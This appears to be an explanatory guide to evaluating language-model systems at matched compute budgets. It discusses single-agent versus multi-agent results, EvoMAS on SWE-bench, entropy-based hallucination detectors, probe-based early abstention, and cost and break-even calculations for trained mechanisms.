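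The study gave the systems the same token limit, but the single agent usually used fewer tokens. In one analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent's visible reasoning averaged between 217 and 286 tokens, depending on which systems answered correctly, while the chain of workers averaged between 483 and 565. By the directional rule, this difference strengthens the results in which the single agent won or tied.

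With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder dataset, debate scored higher than the single agent at every token limit, for instance 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Much of that gap may have come from unused budget, since a prompt that encouraged the single agent to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5%.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. A message that one agent writes for another can't contain more information about the answer than the full context it came from. This guarantees the single agent an advantage only if it uses its context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the chain of workers did clearly better than the single agent. A more elaborate system could therefore be worth its extra complexity when documents are long or noisy.

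A small test can be inconclusive even when budgets are matched. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) compared ways of dividing a tax decision among agents, using 40 synthetic cases and five runs of each. With matched tokens, a single agent was 6.5 points less accurate than the best multi-agent arrangement, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The evaluator would need more cases to settle that comparison.

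### An elaborate system that kept its lead

In *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the more complex system did hold up against baselines with large budgets. EvoMAS designs a new multi-agent system for each task. It runs several designs from a pool and has a language model judge the results. Another model then changes the prompts, tools, choice of models or connections between agents, or combines two designs. The best design gives the answer and joins the pool for later tasks.

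Hu and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Agents' model | System | Tokens | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single agent | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| | Single agent, repeated in a loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| | Best of 6 attempts | 24 million | 37.0% |
| | Best of 10 attempts | 40 million | 37.8% |
| | EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |
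| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Single agent, repeated in a loop | 31 million | 71.4% |
| | EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1% |

The best-of-10 baseline used 38% more tokens than EvoMAS, but its solve rate was 4.9 points lower. This is much better evidence for EvoMAS than its 9-point lead over an ordinary single agent, because higher total token use can't explain its advantage over best-of-10.

In the first comparison, Claude 4 Sonnet designed the systems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran, so some of the lead may come from a stronger model's planning. Claude 4 Sonnet helped the baselines only by choosing among finished attempts. The second comparison avoids this problem by using Claude 4.5 Sonnet for both jobs, but its only matched baseline is the loop, which had added nothing with the older model. Best-of-10 with the newer model would have been a harder test. Hu and colleagues also started the pool with human-designed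 systems, and without them EvoMAS did much worse on a set of reasoning tasks.

EvoMAS always answers, so its lead is evidence about accuracy. But it shows that matched budgets don't automatically favour the simple system.

### How many answers a detector needs

Methods for spotting wrong answers also differ in how much they run and in the access they need:

| Family | Work per question | Access |
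| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability or entropy | One answer | Token probabilities |
| Probe | One answer and a very small classifier | Internal activations |
| Self-check | One answer and a second, short call | Text, and sometimes token probabilities |
| Separate verifier | One answer and a call to another model | Text |
| Agreement among samples | Usually five or more answers | Text |

A method in the last row costs several times as much as one in the first, so by the directional rule a tie between them counts against sampling. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, found many such ties. They measured how spread out the model's probabilities were at each token of its answer, a quantity called entropy. Their score is

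score = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

where F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is at most x. If the average entropy is higher than 80% of the reference tokens and the highest is above 99%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89, and the answer looks suspicious.

They compared 17 detectors on 80 combinations of model and dataset. Their score had an average rank of 6.29, close to the best method's 6.16, and wasn't statistically significantly different from the leading methods that use several samples. They calculated F and the AUROCs from the same 500 answers, which would normally make a detector look too good, but the risk is small here because the best version of the score doesn't use labels.

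The plain average of the token entropies also did well, and it needs no reference set. For GPT-4o-mini, it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight datasets, for example 0.68 against 0.54 on school arithmetic. For Llama-3-8B, its AUROC was higher on five of the eight. Villani and colleagues used questions with short answers, and Vashurin and colleagues found that sampling added nothing to token probabilities on such questions. Sampling gave a much better signal for long answers, so the extra compute is easier to justify there.

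Average ranks can hide large differences on particular tasks. A method based on text embeddings scored 0.86 on trivia questions with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.72 for the new entropy score. An evaluator should therefore compare methods on the intended kind of question before ruling out a compute-heavy baseline.

### Abstaining partway through an answer

Most abstention methods use at least as much compute as a plain answer. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead saves compute by stopping the model as soon as its reasoning looks unlikely to succeed.

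Their method uses a probe that reads the model's activations after every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3, the model should stop and abstain when its chance of success falls below 0.3. To train the probe, the researchers let the model finish many solutions and labeled every position in each solution right or wrong according to its final answer.

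They tested two small models on school arithmetic and competition maths. The competition results show the largest differences. When each system answered only 10% of the questions, the share of wrong answers was:

| Model | Always answer | Best probe or prompt at a fixed point | Stop at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 84% | 66% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57% | 25% | 9% |

The fixed-point methods decided whether to abstain either before the answer began or after 100 tokens. On average, the new method abstained in the first half of the solution. At 90% abstention, it saved 92–95% as many tokens as a probe that decided before the model wrote anything. At 10% abstention, it saved 63–86% as many.

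The main baseline missing from this comparison is a probe that reads the finished answer. The new method can use the whole solution, while the methods it is compared with use at most 100 tokens, so some of its lead could come from reading more rather than from stopping at the right time. Davidov and colleagues also didn't test agreement among samples. A filter based on agreement would use more compute because it needs several full solutions, so beating it would be strong evidence for the new method, but losing to it would be inconclusive.

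Suppose a model reads a 200-token question and normally writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning. It declines 400 of 1,000 questions, stopping after 1,200 tokens of reasoning on average. The 600 answered questions use 3,200 tokens each and the 400 declined ones average 1,400, for a total of 2.48 million. Finishing every solution and then applying a threshold would use 3.2 million, so stopping early saves 22.5%, or 720 tokens per question asked. Stopping early saves much less when answers are short.

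### Training, labels and tuning

A trained mechanism may be cheap to run but expensive to build. The fair cost per question is

cost per question = running cost + building cost / number of questions

where the building cost includes training compute, labels and tuning runs. The mechanism becomes cheaper than a baseline after

break-even number = extra building cost / saving per question

Suppose a probe needs 2,000 labelled answers. At the prices in the earlier example, generating the answers costs $3.40, and having people label them at $1 each costs $2,000. Once trained, the probe adds almost nothing to the plain model's cost of $1.70 per 1,000 questions, while a ten-sample filter costs $17.00 per 1,000. The probe therefore saves 1.53 cents per question and recovers its $2,003.40 setup cost after about 131,000 questions.

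If a model can supply the labels for one cent each, the cost of building the probe falls to $23.40, and the probe breaks even after about 1,500 questions. The source of the labels affects the building cost here far more than the training does. If the probe stops working when the subject changes, as many probes do, the developer has to pay for new labels, and only the questions asked before the change count towards breaking even.

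The same calculation works in tokens. If the early-stopping probe trains on 5,000 full solutions of 3,200 tokens each, generating them takes 16 million tokens. If the probe then saves 720 tokens per question, it breaks even after about 22,000 questions. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but a research tool with a few hundred users would not. Maths answers are easy to check automatically, but other subjects would add labelling costs.

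EvoMAS uses compute to search for designs while it works through tasks. Its pool of designs stabilises after roughly 300–400 tasks, according to Hu and colleagues, and later tasks need only a choice of design and a single run. Later tasks should therefore use less compute, but a developer with only 50 tasks would use most of the compute on the search.

The compute total should also include tuning runs. In a simulation in *PACE*, a developer tries 20 designs that are all exactly as good as the baseline and picks the one that does best on 100 questions. Judging the winner on those same questions wrongly indicates a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% on new questions. The search also raises total compute to 5.8 times that of the final test. The developer should report that total unless the baseline has had a search of similar size.

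### Choosing tokens, money or latency

Matching total tokens is the best way to compare how well two methods use computation when both systems use the same model. Token counts don't change when a provider changes its prices, so other researchers can check them. Matching only reasoning tokens is a narrower test of whether to divide the reasoning among several agents, and it leaves out the tokens agents use to read each other's messages.

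Token counts are misleading when the models differ in size. Generating a token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic as with a 7-billion-parameter model of the same type, so a small model that writes 1,000 tokens can use much less arithmetic than a large one that writes 300. Equal spending is usually a better basis for comparison in this case, and also when one system uses paid searches or other paid tools. For models that run on the developer's own hardware, arithmetic or machine time can replace money as the measure. Since prices change quickly, a report that compares systems at equal spending should also give the token counts and the date of the prices.

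Matching methods on latency is right when someone is waiting for the answer, as in a live conversation. This favours parallel sampling over verifiers and agents, which have to work in sequence. Latency also depends on how busy the hardware is, and ten parallel samples take as long as the slowest one. For work that runs overnight, latency hardly matters, and methods should be matched on money or tokens instead.

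Sometimes labels or searches are scarcer than compute. A company may have plenty of computing power but only 200 doctor-labelled answers, or a search service may allow only three queries per question. Both systems should then have the same labels or the same number of searches, even if their token counts differ. Comparing systems at a single budget may also not be enough, since Singhi and colleagues found that voting was better at small budgets and verification at large ones. When the budget in real use is uncertain, the evaluator should run both systems at several budgets and report where their performance curves cross.
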